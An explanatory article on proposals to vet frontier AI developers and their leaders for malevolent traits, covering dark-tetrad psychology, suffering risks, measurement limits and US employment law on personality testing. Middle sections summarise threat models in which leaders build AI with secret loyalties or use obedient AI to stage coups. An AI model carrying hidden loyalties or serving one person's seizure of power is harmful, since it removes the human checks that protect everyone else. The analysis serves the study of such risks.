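# Proposals to vet frontier AI developers and their leaders for malevolent traits

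## The case for vetting people who control advanced AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Each is controlled by a handful of people, and a small group of writers has proposed checking those people for cruelty, callousness and manipulativeness. Most of these writers study the long-term future, especially catastrophes that would cause suffering on an enormous scale. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that leaders with such traits helped to bring about some of the worst events in history, and that powerful technology could let later leaders do much worse. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests one possible remedy, making "non-malevolence" a condition of political office or of influence over powerful new technologies. 80,000 Hours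 does not claim to know how large the problem is, and it knows of very little work on it.

### Malevolence and the dark tetrad

Malevolence here means having unusually high levels of traits that make a person more likely to harm others or ignore their suffering. Althaus and Baumann describe it using four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad.

Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive for one's own ends, as when a manager befriends a rival to collect secrets for later use. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a strong need for admiration. A narcissistic founder might believe that nobody else can save the company and hear every objection as an insult. Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt. Someone high in it might wreck a colleague's career for a small advantage and never think of it again. Sadism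 is pleasure in other people's pain, as when a boss enjoys making subordinates cry.

All four traits lie on a continuum. Many people flatter their superiors or enjoy a political opponent's mishap, as Althaus and Baumann point out, but very few would enjoy watching torture. *What is malevolence?*, a later essay, draws on a survey of more than 37,000 people in which almost 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if they had to go to hell with them. Some respondents were surely joking or thinking of one particular enemy. Still, the figure shows why a sharp line between malevolent people and everyone else would be partly arbitrary. In this literature, "malevolent" describes the far end of a range and is not a diagnosis.

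The traits tend to occur together, so some psychologists treat them as expressions of a single "dark factor", which is a tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense and to hold beliefs that justify doing so. Those beliefs can be sincere. *What is malevolence?* gives the example of Stalin, who probably had highly elevated dark traits but repeatedly risked prison and death for communism. Similarly, a sincere wish to make AI safe or beneficial does not rule out malevolent traits.

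A clean medical history does not show that someone lacks malevolent traits. The people in clinics and prisons are mostly those whose traits have got them into trouble. Althaus and Baumann worry more about people who are cruel and manipulative but control their impulses well, since they have no reason to see a therapist and strong reasons to hide their traits. Psychologists have no established test that would be hard for a clever person of this kind to fake.

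### Suffering risks and obedient AI

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that arises as a by-product of other goals (factory farming is a small-scale precedent), suffering that occurs in nature without anyone's involvement, and suffering that someone inflicts on purpose. Malevolent leaders are most directly relevant to deliberate harm, but a leader who is indifferent to suffering could also allow a great deal of it as a by-product of other goals.

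Even people who take outcomes worse than extinction seriously think they are unlikely. 80,000 Hours' *S-risks* gives a perpetual totalitarian dictatorship as one example, and guesses that outcomes this bad are much less likely than extinction itself. The case for working to prevent them rests on how bad they would be and how few people work on them, which 80,000 Hours estimates at fewer than 50 worldwide.

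Much AI safety research aims at alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what the people in charge of it intend. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that alignment with human intent would not be enough to prevent s-risks. One reason is that if a single person gives the orders, a more obedient system makes the outcome follow that person's values more closely, whatever they are. Human subordinates carry out a ruler's wishes imperfectly because they misunderstand orders, stall, leak information, resign and occasionally rebel. A perfectly obedient AI workforce would do none of this, and its owner could make as many copies of it as the hardware allowed.

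### The argument step by step

The risk argument makes four claims:

1. People with malevolent traits seek power more than others do.
2. Some of them reach it.
3. Advanced AI removes a powerful person's need for other people's cooperation.
4. The result could be permanent.

The claim about seeking power has reasonable but thin support. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2019 study by Houston in which all four dark traits, especially narcissism and psychopathy, were associated with a stronger motivation to attain power. It also cites work by O'Reilly and Pfeffer suggesting that narcissistic people are more willing to engage in office politics and rate themselves as better at it. The evidence on sadism is weaker, because its apparent link with wanting dominance may come entirely from its overlap with the other traits. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of workplace studies of Machiavellianism,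 narcissism and psychopathy, found that most of the studies surveyed people only once and relied on self-reports, which may be unreliable when participants are dishonest.

Some malevolent people have clearly reached power. Hitler had the executions of the 1944 plotters filmed, and Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. It is much harder to show that their personalities, rather than their circumstances, produced the atrocities. Althaus and Baumann accept that extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than individual personalities, and that power tends to corrupt those who hold it. They also note that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, which would create a spurious correlation between the two. Their main reply is that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but caused far less harm.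 This is only weak evidence, because the three men governed in very different decades. Althaus and Baumann also attribute wider dangers to malevolent leaders, such as great-power war and reckless arms races, but they call the evidence for this "fairly weak" and describe themselves as "only somewhat confident".

The third claim is a forecast that history cannot test. Dictators today depend on soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom may refuse an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that military and government leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to them. It also argues that leaders of AI projects could build systems with secret loyalties to one person or group. A would-be ruler would then not need to recruit human supporters. The argument assumes AI that surpasses top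 human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. If that assumption holds, this seems to be the strongest part of the case, because the mechanism is clear and requires no theory of personality. The argument applies to well-meaning leaders as much as to cruel ones, though malevolence would affect how a leader behaves once nobody can refuse an order.

The claim about permanence is the most speculative of the four. Althaus and Baumann ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient, generally intelligent AI and with mind uploading, a hypothetical technology that would copy a mind onto a computer. Uploading would remove a limit that every dictatorship so far has faced, the dictator's mortality. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that an AI agent with fixed goals would have strong incentives to preserve them, in itself and in its successors,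 so the goals of the first system able to defeat its rivals might prevail for a very long time.

Jim Buhler, who has written several essays on malevolent control of AI, thinks it very unlikely by default that any agent would ever create astronomical suffering out of sadism. In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (2025), he also worries that publicity for the idea could spread the attitudes it warns against. His doubt about sadism is a fair objection to the most extreme scenario but a weaker one to milder scenarios. An ordinary dictatorship with an army that never disobeys would be bad enough, and Althaus and Baumann also expect malevolent leaders to take bigger risks, ignore warning signs during AI development and make threats more readily, none of which requires a wish for astronomical suffering.

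The full argument needs all four claims, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. However, a case for vetting can be made without the claim that malevolent people seek power more than others do. *What is malevolence?* argues that the risk would be considerable even if the people who control powerful AI were no more malevolent than the general population. According to the essay, about 3% of the people who take the dark-factor survey on its creators' website give a set of answers that would be concerning from someone with significant influence over such AI. If twenty people hold such influence and each has an independent 3% chance of falling in that group, the chance that at least one does is about 46%. Visitors to a personality website are not a random sample of humanity, though, and having one such person among twenty is very different from having that person in sole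 charge.

### Dark traits among executives

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019), a meta-analysis that pooled 92 independent samples from earlier studies, found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader, and a weak negative correlation between those tendencies and being an effective leader. Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, but women with the same tendencies were not, and they received worse ratings. Iowa State University (2018) announced the research, which found that headlines claiming one chief executive in five is a psychopath were overblown. The paper concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders "may be overblown".

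The kind of leadership also seems to matter. According to *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, a study of why people want to lead, the meta-analytic link held for the number of leadership positions a person had occupied but not for peers' ratings of informal leadership. People with these traits may be better at getting appointed to lead than at persuading others to follow them. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists become leaders more often but are no more effective in the role, and that their extraversion can explain why they become leaders more often.

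Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on the test used. *What is malevolence?* reports a meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues that put the prevalence of psychopathy at 4.5% among adults generally and 12.9% in samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives. The general figure falls to 1.2% when researchers use the Psychopathy Checklist, which gives more weight to criminal behaviour. None of these numbers is a very reliable estimate of how many corporate leaders are psychopaths.

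The best evidence against the idea that such people rise comes from *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020), which compared personality tests that students had completed at university with the power the same people held in their organisations about 14 years later. In two studies, of 457 and 214 people, extraverts had gained power but disagreeable people had not. The standardised effect of disagreeableness was 0.045 in the first study and 0.02 in the second, compared with roughly 0.25 for extraversion, and neither effect of disagreeableness was distinguishable from zero. Disagreeable people's intimidating behaviour helped them gain power, but their lack of generosity hurt them, and the effects cancelled out.

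These findings may not fully apply to AI companies. Disagreeableness is a broader and milder trait than malevolence, and founders do not have to win promotion. Medical Xpress (2020) reported Anderson's caution that the findings do not bear directly on electoral politics. Reynolds, writing for the British Psychological Society, suggested that disagreeable people might still do better in industries that place no value on kindness, although Anderson and colleagues had tested whether combative workplaces favoured them and found no significant difference.

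Selfish and manipulative people rose neither faster nor more slowly than others, which also suggests that these organisations were not filtering them out. Landay and Harms draw a similar lesson from the meta-analysis. They think the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but that selection fails to screen out dangerous people, at least when the candidates are men. The average matters less than usual for frontier AI, because there are so few positions and one bad appointment could be enough to cause serious harm. *What is malevolence?* lists the distribution of dark traits among AI developers as an open research question.

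### Who controls a frontier developer

The chief executive decides what the company trains, whom it hires and when it releases a model. The directors can normally dismiss the chief executive. A controlling shareholder has enough votes to choose and remove the directors, and is sometimes also the chief executive. Staff with access to the models have less visible control. Even a fairly junior engineer may be able to alter a model's training or copy the model itself. Government officials can buy the technology, regulate it or, in an emergency, try to commandeer it. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the 2025 report, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI.

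Proposals to protect against these people take two forms. Personal screening means judging whether a particular person's character or record makes them unfit for a position, as when a board interviews a candidate's former colleagues. Structural checks are rules, divisions of power or technical safeguards that limit whoever holds the position, such as a requirement that two people approve any change to a model's training. The essays on malevolence recommend both. *What is malevolence?* suggests better background checks for high-stakes positions and the decentralisation of power, and Althaus and Baumann concede that democracy and the separation of powers may already be among the best defences available. Screening depends on correctly judging an individual who may be working hard to prevent that. Structural checks don't require such a judgement, but they slow down harmless leaders as well as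 dangerous ones.

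## The 2020 proposal to screen leaders for malevolence, and its successors

Althaus and Baumann published their essay in April 2020 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Their main practical idea was to develop tests for malevolence that a clever person could not easily fake. They would give these tests to candidates for very influential positions, such as head of government or chief executive.

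Althaus and Baumann would also test the people whose feedback trains AI systems, whether one person or a whole panel, to make sure they are not malevolent. Some methods of aligning AI keep a human "in the loop" to give this feedback as the system becomes more capable. That person could have an enormous effect on the future without holding a senior job.

Other parts of the essay are more speculative. If mind uploading becomes possible, Althaus and Baumann would screen the first people to be uploaded. They would also want parents to select against strongly malevolent traits if parents begin choosing embryos for intelligence or personality. Althaus and Baumann do not advocate genetic enhancement in itself, and they warn that a totalitarian government could use it to breed out rebelliousness.

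One objection is that many people could already see what Hitler, Stalin and Mao were like, and it didn't help. Althaus and Baumann reply that these suspicions never became common knowledge. Anyone who voiced them risked reprisals, and without objective evidence others could dismiss the accusation as slander. A test that everyone trusted would have let people act on their suspicions together, which might have kept these men from power. This argument is reasonable, but it requires much more than an accurate test. People would also have to believe the results and have a strong norm of acting on them, all before the dangerous person could ban the test.

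Althaus and Baumann do not expect every institution to adopt tests for malevolent traits, but they think it would be valuable if even a few companies or government departments did. They compare the tests' role in hiring to that of a security clearance, for which governments interview former spouses and neighbours and review psychiatric records. Most people would find such scrutiny unacceptable for a routine job but not for one with very high stakes.

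### The measures and their weaknesses

Most existing measures of dark traits are questionnaires or interviews, and a clever candidate can lie in either. *What is malevolence?* reports that about 12% of respondents to the dark-factor survey disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. Presumably far fewer would disagree if they were applying to run a company.

Questionnaires and interviews can also measure the wrong thing. The Psychopathy Checklist has 20 items in two groups. One covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, while the other covers impulsiveness, angry outbursts and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that people who score high on the cruelty group and low on the impulsiveness group are probably more dangerous than people who score high on both, even though the latter would have higher total scores.

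Candidates would find it harder to cheat on an assessment by former colleagues than on a form they fill in themselves. Still, a manipulative candidate may have charmed those colleagues, and could bribe or pressure them to lie. Althaus and Baumann consider such reports valuable but unlikely to solve the whole problem.

Althaus and Baumann suggest hiring private investigators to make background checks of a person's past conduct thorough, but the self-controlled people they worry about most generally have no convictions to find. Even when investigators do find something, it may not be enough. Political campaigns often uncover a candidate's past misconduct, but the evidence has to be very strong to change the minds of the candidate's own supporters.

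Another option is to infer personality from how someone performs on a task, without telling them which trait the task is meant to reveal. After what they call a cursory reading of the literature, Althaus and Baumann concluded that the few tests of this kind have low validity, meaning that they measure the intended trait poorly.

Brain measures might be the hardest to fake. A scanner could show whether someone feels distress or pleasure at the sight of a person or animal in pain. But this would need a lot of scientific progress, and scanners are expensive. Researchers would have to train the method on people already known to be malevolent, most of whom are diagnosed psychopaths, so it may not recognise malevolent people who have escaped detection. Althaus and Baumann also raise the ethical objection that using scans means judging people by their brains instead of their behaviour.

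### Misuse, discrimination and error

Althaus and Baumann warn that governments could use a trusted test to brand their opponents as psychopaths. The more people trust the test, the more damage a false result would do. They worry that testing may be unfair to people who cannot change their traits and have done nothing wrong, though they point out that selection procedures already favour traits that people do not choose, such as intelligence. They also fear that testing could encourage employers to use personality tests everywhere.

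They also warn that any imperfect test will label some harmless people malevolent and miss some malevolent ones. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 candidates are dangerously malevolent, and that a test correctly classifies 90% of them and 90% of the others. It would catch 27 of the 30 but also flag 97 harmless people, so almost four in five of the people it flagged would be harmless.

A stricter cutoff reduces false accusations but misses more of the dangerous people. If the test flagged 1% of harmless candidates and half of the malevolent ones, it would flag about 25 people, 15 of them malevolent, and miss the other 15 malevolent candidates. Which cutoff is better depends on what happens to the people who fail. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a second interview, but it is a serious injustice if it ends a career and becomes public. These figures assume that the test works equally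 well on everyone, but the most dangerous candidates would try hardest to beat it.

### Buhler's case for work on malevolent control

In 2023, Jim Buhler asked whether there should be a separate line of research on malevolent people controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. Much work on AI governance aims to stop careless companies from cutting corners. Buhler thinks such work won't necessarily stop someone who wants to do harm, whether that person is a senior researcher, a politician, a spy or an outside hacker.

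Much of Buhler's case is about how bad the results could be and how long they could last. A malevolent developer might deliberately bring about something worse than extinction, rather than cause a catastrophe by accident as a careless one might. Buhler also expects malevolent people to be more likely to lock in their values permanently. One of his examples is the pharaoh Akhenaten, who suppressed the worship of Egyptian gods other than Aten. The old religion gradually returned after Akhenaten died, but it might not have if he had been able to enforce his policy forever.

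The example does little to support the point about malevolence, because Akhenaten's policy shows religious conviction, not cruelty, and a sincere believer may want permanence as much as a sadist does. Buhler has a better argument, which concerns what happens if alignment fails. An AI that imperfectly learned a kind person's values might produce a future with little value, but one that imperfectly learned a cruel person's values could still cause terrible suffering, since suffering may be easier to produce by mistake than a good future. Keeping malevolent people away from AGI would therefore be useful even if nobody learns to align it reliably.

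Buhler gives several arguments against his own view:

- Ordinary security may already stop many malevolent people. A hacker with no cruel intentions might steal a model and sell it to someone worse, and the defences against that hacker needn't involve any judgement about malevolence.
- An AI system could become hostile or seek conflict because of how it was trained, without any malevolent person's influence.
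- The scenarios are unlikely, and most of the expected harm comes from a few extreme ones. Some people reasonably object to setting priorities on that basis.
- Publicity could backfire, a worry he raised again in his later essay on sadism.

He thought these objections might be as strong as his arguments in favour, and he had spent only a few weeks on the subject. He mainly produced a list of research questions, such as which traits matter besides the dark tetrad (he suggested spite, an unforgiving nature and unbending pride), who will make the important decisions about AGI, and what behaviour their colleagues should watch for. The measures he thought worth studying included background checks and structural checks such as limiting access to sensitive information and making sure that nobody can take a crucial decision alone.

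### The argument about faking

80,000 Hours had listed malevolent actors as a potential top priority in 2022, but there was little visible progress on tests for malevolence. Jamie Harris, who runs a talent-search organisation, tried to revive the idea in *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks* (2024). Harris suggested testing staff at AGI labs, political candidates, civil servants and staff at organisations inspired by effective altruism. Those organisations could try the tests first, and smaller AI companies could use them before frontier developers did.

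Harris describes two ways to use a malevolence score. With a binding cutoff, a company would reject anyone who scored above a set level. With advisory use, a hiring manager would weigh the score against everything else. Harris expects advisory use to come first because it is easier to introduce. It also limits the harm from a weak test, but it leaves the decision with someone whom the candidate may have charmed, which is the problem the test was meant to solve. A binding cutoff would avoid that problem, but it would reject anyone the test wrongly scored above the cutoff.

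A company could test people when hiring them, before promoting them or during regular reviews. Harris is most optimistic about testing at hiring, since it is generally easier to reject a candidate than to dismiss an employee. That may be true of most staff, but founders do not apply for their jobs, so screening applicants could miss the people with the most power over a frontier developer.

Harris also argues that noisy, imperfect screening is probably better than none, and notes that the present system already involves much informal, disorganised screening. Governments and employers do use imperfect tests. American agencies, for example, rely on polygraphs, which are between 77% and 95% accurate according to an estimate Harris cites. However, an imperfect test can do harm if the wrong people pass. If three of a hundred candidates are skilled deceivers who always pass, and the test rejects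 twenty of the others, the share of deceivers among the remaining candidates rises from 3% to 3.75%, and the deceivers can now cite the test as evidence of their good character.

William McAuliffe, whose doctoral research was on reducing the effect of faking on measures of good and bad character, was much less optimistic in a comment on Harris's post. He wrote that he had begun with high hopes for better behavioural experiments and for analysing people's free writing, but by the time he left the field, he doubted that any easy improvement would both make a real difference and work on a large scale.

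His main reason was that measures which are harder to fake tend to be much noisier, so the fakeable ones often predict an individual's behaviour better. For example, if everyone exaggerates their kindness by about the same amount, their questionnaire scores will all be too high but will still rank them in roughly the right order. A test that nobody can fake, but that gives the same person a different score each week, would rank them almost at random. This argument assumes that everyone exaggerates equally, which may be fairly safe for ordinary job applicants but is doubtful for the rare person who is both highly malevolent and very good at hiding it.

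McAuliffe also denied that the field is neglected. Psychologists have worked hard on questionnaires that make people choose between statements, which they hope are harder to fake. He thought a stronger signal from an unfakeable measure might require something as invasive as collecting all of a person's online writing without permission.

Clare Diane Harris, who had commented on a draft of the post, agreed with McAuliffe that questionnaires are useless or worse for screening, but thought that physical measures deserved more research. These would not have to work on a large scale, because few positions are important enough to need them, and even an expensive and inconvenient test could be worthwhile if a company used it on only a handful of people.

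Her favourite candidate was pupil response to upsetting pictures, because people do not consciously control the muscles involved. She described a study of 82 men in British secure psychiatric hospitals. The pupils of men who scored high on the cruelty and manipulation items of the Psychopathy Checklist widened less in the first two seconds after a negative image than those of low scorers. A study of 73 male prisoners with histories of serious violent or sexual offences found weak correlations in the same direction. She accepted that both studies were too small to be useful on their own. Prisoners and psychiatric patients are also poor stand-ins for successful executives, a problem Althaus and Baumann identified in brain research.

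Since any one of these measures is weak, she proposed combining several whose errors are unrelated. If a company used two tests like the invented one above, with independent errors, and flagged only people who failed both, it would flag about 24 of the 30 malevolent candidates and about 10 of the 970 harmless ones. About seven in ten of those flagged would be malevolent, compared with about two in ten for a single test. But nobody has shown that the errors of real measures are independent, and she said she did not know whether such measures could be found. Anxiety about being tested, for instance, could affect several physical measures at once.

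Another commenter defended reports by colleagues, arguing that people with malevolent traits often find it hard to stay undiscovered and have to keep changing their social circles. Clare Diane Harris accepted this for people who are not yet powerful, but colleagues of a powerful person may fear that the person will work out who criticised them and retaliate. At AI companies, one of the more practical methods therefore works worst on a sitting chief executive.

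McAuliffe seems more convincing about what is possible now. Clare Diane Harris makes a good case for research, but the evidence she cites is far from enough to support a test that a board could fairly use to reject someone.

### Background checks and other proposals

Michael Watkins, a professor at the business school IMD, proposed a similar idea outside the literature on s-risks. IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and takes the American military's screening of weapons staff as a model. Watkins included an illustrative questionnaire, which he said was not a real instrument. He thought its sections on poor impulse control, mistrust and lack of empathy would be enough to rule out chief executives with dark personalities.

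This seems wrong for the people Althaus and Baumann have in mind, who have excellent impulse control and would not admit to lacking empathy. Other sections cover panic attacks, low mood and hearing voices. These might matter for someone guarding a nuclear weapon, but they do not indicate cruelty, and a test that screens for them along with malevolence would exclude many harmless people because of their mental health.

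Ordinary background checks have wider support. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts from AI labs, universities and civil society about 50 practices that labs might adopt. They invited 92 people in April and May 2023, and 51 responded. One optional statement was that labs should perform rigorous background checks before appointing directors, senior executives and key employees. Of the 38 people who answered it, 31 agreed and two disagreed.

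Respondents gave background checks an average rating of 1.3 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Those from AI labs gave 1.6 and the others 1.2, but the difference was not statistically significant. It is probably not specific to background checks, because lab respondents rated the 50 practices higher overall. The average for all the practices was 1.39, so background checks were not especially popular. Respondents gave a similar rating, 1.4, to a structural check that would require at least two people to make critical decisions about a model.

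Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of their statements made agreement easier. The statement on background checks does not mention personality, so a respondent could have agreed while thinking only of criminal records or foreign spies. The survey shows that some experts in 2023 supported looking into the people who run AI companies, but not that they supported testing them for malevolence.

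*What is malevolence?* argues that more intrusive and costly checks are easier to justify as the stakes rise. It also suggests giving whistleblowers somewhere to take their concerns and paying their legal costs. It encourages journalists to investigate anyone who looks likely to gain a very large amount of power, whether or not that person seems malevolent. These methods have the advantage of examining conduct, and unlike questionnaires and brain scans, they don't depend on the subject's cooperation.

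The same essay asks whether advanced AI could help develop better detection methods, and whether a person's conversations with a language model could reveal malevolent traits. A model can read far more of someone's writing than a human assessor could, so McAuliffe's disappointing experience with text analysis may not rule out this approach. But candidates could learn to write in ways that hide these traits, or have another model write for them. At a frontier developer, the person being assessed might also control the company that built the assessing model.

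None of these writers fully explains how screening would work. Althaus and Baumann do not say who would test a chief executive. Jamie Harris describes a cutoff without proposing a number. *What is malevolence?* recommends thinking in probabilities, such as a 30% chance that someone has highly elevated traits, but does not say what a board should do with such a figure. Watkins would bar leaders from AI companies if they were found to be making "dark decisions", but does not say who would have the authority to make that finding or enforce the ban. A company hiring a new employee can settle most of these details itself, within the limits of employment law. It is much less clear who could settle them for a founder who already runs the company and can outvote everyone else.

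## Karraker v. Rent-A-Center and the law on personality testing at work

American law lets employers test a candidate's personality but restricts medical examinations, and a test for psychopathy could count as either. The main statute is the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), which covers mental as well as physical disabilities. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center, Inc.* (2005), the Seventh Circuit (the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin) ruled on the case of a company that thought it was only testing personality.

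### The promotion test at Rent-A-Center

The brothers Steven, Michael and Christopher Karraker worked for Rent-A-Center, a chain of rent-to-own furniture and appliance stores. Most new employees started as account managers, and anyone who wanted a promotion had to take nine tests covering language, mathematics, interests and personality. The personality questions included 502 from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which psychologists developed to help diagnose psychiatric disorders.

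The MMPI's scales include depression, hysteria, paranoia, mania and one called Psychopathic Deviate. Rent-A-Center scored all nine tests together and would not consider promoting anyone who had more than 12 "weighted deviations", so an employee could lose any chance of promotion because of the MMPI alone. All three brothers had more than 12. They sued on behalf of the employees at 106 stores in Illinois.

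The company argued that it had measured personality, not illness. It noted that no psychologist had interpreted the answers and that it had scored them with a method meant for employers instead of the one clinicians use. The trial court agreed. On appeal, the company compared the feelings measured by the depression scale to those of a fan whose team has lost the World Series, and suggested that someone might score high because he had lost his keys that morning. The judges wondered why any employer would reject a manager for that. They reasoned that either the MMPI was a very poor predictor of who would manage well or it measured more than a passing mood.

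The Seventh Circuit decided that the scoring method did not matter much, because the effect on people with mental disorders was similar either way. A high score on the paranoia scale does not prove that someone has paranoid personality disorder, but a person who has it would probably score high and could lose a promotion because of it. The court therefore held that the MMPI was a medical examination and that Rent-A-Center had broken the law by using it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, the trial court then ordered the company to remove the test results from its premises and ignore them in employment decisions.

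The ruling is narrower than it may seem. Rent-A-Center wanted a finding that the ADA did not cover its test, so it never argued that the test was necessary for its business. Both sides agreed to treat employees seeking promotion like outside applicants, and the court did not examine whether that was right. MTTLR's *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008), a post from a technology law journal, describes a split with the more lenient Eighth Circuit, which had allowed a Missouri city to use the MMPI to screen police applicants. The post sides with the Seventh Circuit.

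### Before an offer, after an offer and during employment

The questions an employer may ask depend on the timing. *Questions and Answers*, from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA, distinguishes three stages.

Before making an offer, an employer may not conduct a medical examination or ask questions likely to reveal a disability, even if they are relevant to the job. It may ask about skills, past work and criminal convictions. The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) adds that an employer may not ask friends, relatives or former employers anything it could not ask the candidate. An AI company could therefore ask a candidate's former colleagues whether the candidate had lied to them or punished people who disagreed, but not whether the candidate had ever seen a psychiatrist.

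After making a conditional offer, the employer may conduct medical examinations if it examines everyone entering the same category of job. These examinations need not relate to the work. But the offer must be real, meaning the employer has already considered all the non-medical information it could reasonably get. If it withdraws the offer because of a disability, it must show that its reason was "job-related and consistent with business necessity".

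Once someone has started work, the examination itself has to meet that standard. The employer generally needs a reasonable belief, based on objective evidence, that a medical condition will make the employee dangerous or unable to do essential parts of the job. Employers may require routine periodic examinations only in jobs that affect public safety, such as police officer or airline pilot. An AI company that tested existing staff at regular reviews, as Jamie Harris proposed, would therefore struggle to defend the practice if the test were medical.

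The Ninth Circuit's *Kris Indergard v. Georgia-Pacific Corporation* (2009) shows how an ordinary test can become a medical examination. Georgia-Pacific required a mill worker to pass a physical assessment before she returned to work after knee surgery. An occupational therapist had her lift weights and walk on a treadmill, which might have been acceptable as a test of whether she could do the job. But the therapist also recorded her heart rate and breathing after the treadmill, which helped make the assessment a medical examination. The court noted that the limits on medical examinations protect all employees, whether or not they have a disability. The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in California, where several frontier AI developers have their headquarters.

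### Testing a research chief for psychopathy

Suppose a Californian AI company is about to hire a research chief who will control the training of its models. Before making an offer, the directors ask a psychologist to use the Psychopathy Checklist to find out whether the leading candidate is a psychopath.

This would probably be illegal. The EEOC lists eight questions for deciding whether a test is medical, and the answer to one can be enough. They include whether a health professional gives or interprets the test, whether its purpose is to reveal a mental impairment, and whether it normally takes place in a medical setting. The EEOC treats a psychological test as medical if it provides evidence that would lead to identifying a mental disorder. A high score on the checklist would be evidence of antisocial personality disorder, which is listed in the standard American manual of psychiatric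 disorders, although the company could point out that the manual does not list psychopathy as a separate diagnosis. *Human resources and employment screening for psychopathy* (2026), a chapter on the ethics of such screening, notes that nobody can clinically diagnose psychopathy without psychological testing, which complicates any attempt to find it before hiring.

Involving psychologists has caused trouble for much larger employers. Fortune (2015) reported that the EEOC had faulted Target for an assessment in which psychologists interviewed candidates and interpreted their answers. Target then used summaries of the interviews in hiring.

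Federal law would let the directors use the checklist after making a conditional offer, as long as they used it on everyone else they hired for the same kind of job. It is less clear what they could do with a high score. Steverson (2020) argues in *The Ethics of Employment Screening for Psychopathy* that psychopathy would qualify as a disability under the ADA, so screening for it would be illegal. This reading has some support, because Congress expressly excluded pyromania and kleptomania from the Act but not psychopathy. But a disability normally has to limit a major life activity substantially, and someone with a brilliant career might find that hard to prove.

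That may not protect the company. Since Congress amended the Americans with Disabilities Act in 2008, a rejected candidate can claim that an employer regarded them as having an impairment, without showing that it limited them in any way. Withdrawing an offer because a psychologist has called the candidate a psychopath looks very much like regarding them as impaired.

The company's natural defence would be that the candidate is a "direct threat". This requires a significant risk of substantial harm that no reasonable accommodation, meaning a change to the job or workplace, could reduce to an acceptable level. Under federal regulations, employers must consider how severe, likely and imminent the harm is, and the EEOC has said that a speculative or remote risk is not enough. The case for screening AI leaders mostly concerns small probabilities of enormous harm, so it fits this standard badly.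 With the hypothetical test from the discussion of error rates, almost four in five people who failed would be harmless, so a court would have good reason to doubt that any particular person who failed was a significant risk.

The accommodation requirement might also lead the company to adopt structural checks. If the research chief could do the job with a second person approving every change to a model's training, the candidate could argue that this check would reduce the risk enough. The directors would then have to explain why they had withdrawn the offer instead of changing the job.

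An ordinary workplace questionnaire about honesty, teamwork and reactions to criticism would carry less legal risk. The EEOC's *Informal Discussion Letter* (2001) explains that tests of integrity or poor judgement are not medical, even if a psychologist gives them, and that they should be given before a job offer. A second EEOC *Informal Discussion Letter* (2003) puts tests for a quick temper and poor impulse control in the same category. Both letters are staff advice, not official opinions, but they are consistent with the agency's formal guidance.

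The company could still run into legal trouble if it used such a questionnaire to look for psychopathy. Melson-Silimon, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Personality testing and the Americans With Disabilities Act*, review evidence that normal personality traits and personality disorders lie on the same continua. They expect this to lead to more legal challenges, because a test of ordinary personality may also provide evidence of a disorder. For example, many employers use the Hogan Development Survey to identify traits that could derail a manager's career. Its publisher presents it as a workplace measure, but its scales loosely parallel the psychiatric categories of personality disorder. It is uncertain how courts will respond, and Melson-Silimon and colleagues acknowledge that personality tests have faced few legal challenges so far.

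The legally safest tests for a company to use before an offer are therefore the questionnaires that a clever candidate can fake. The EEOC classes MRI scans as medical examinations, so a company could not use the proposed brain scans before an offer. Another proposed alternative, measuring how a candidate's pupils respond to upsetting pictures, would probably also count as medical because it records a physiological response.

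The ADA's confidentiality rules also cause a problem for the original proposal, because Althaus and Baumann hoped that a trusted test would turn private suspicions into common knowledge. A company must keep medical results in separate files, share them only with people who need them for a few permitted purposes, and continue to protect them after the candidate goes elsewhere. A company that rejected a candidate for research chief because of a medical test could not warn the next AI company.

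### Lie detectors, privacy and unequal effects

A polygraph records changes in breathing and heart rate, but it is not a medical examination under the ADA. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008) explains that a different law, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest a lie detector test, or to accept the results of one. A candidate therefore could not address the directors' concerns by volunteering for a polygraph and sending them the report.

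The Act makes exceptions for some security firms and drug manufacturers, and for investigations of specific workplace losses, but none for AI companies. It also exempts government employers and tests that the federal government gives to contractors' staff who do intelligence or counterintelligence work. The government might therefore require some employees of an AI company with such contracts to take a polygraph, but the company could not use the exemption to test the rest of its staff.

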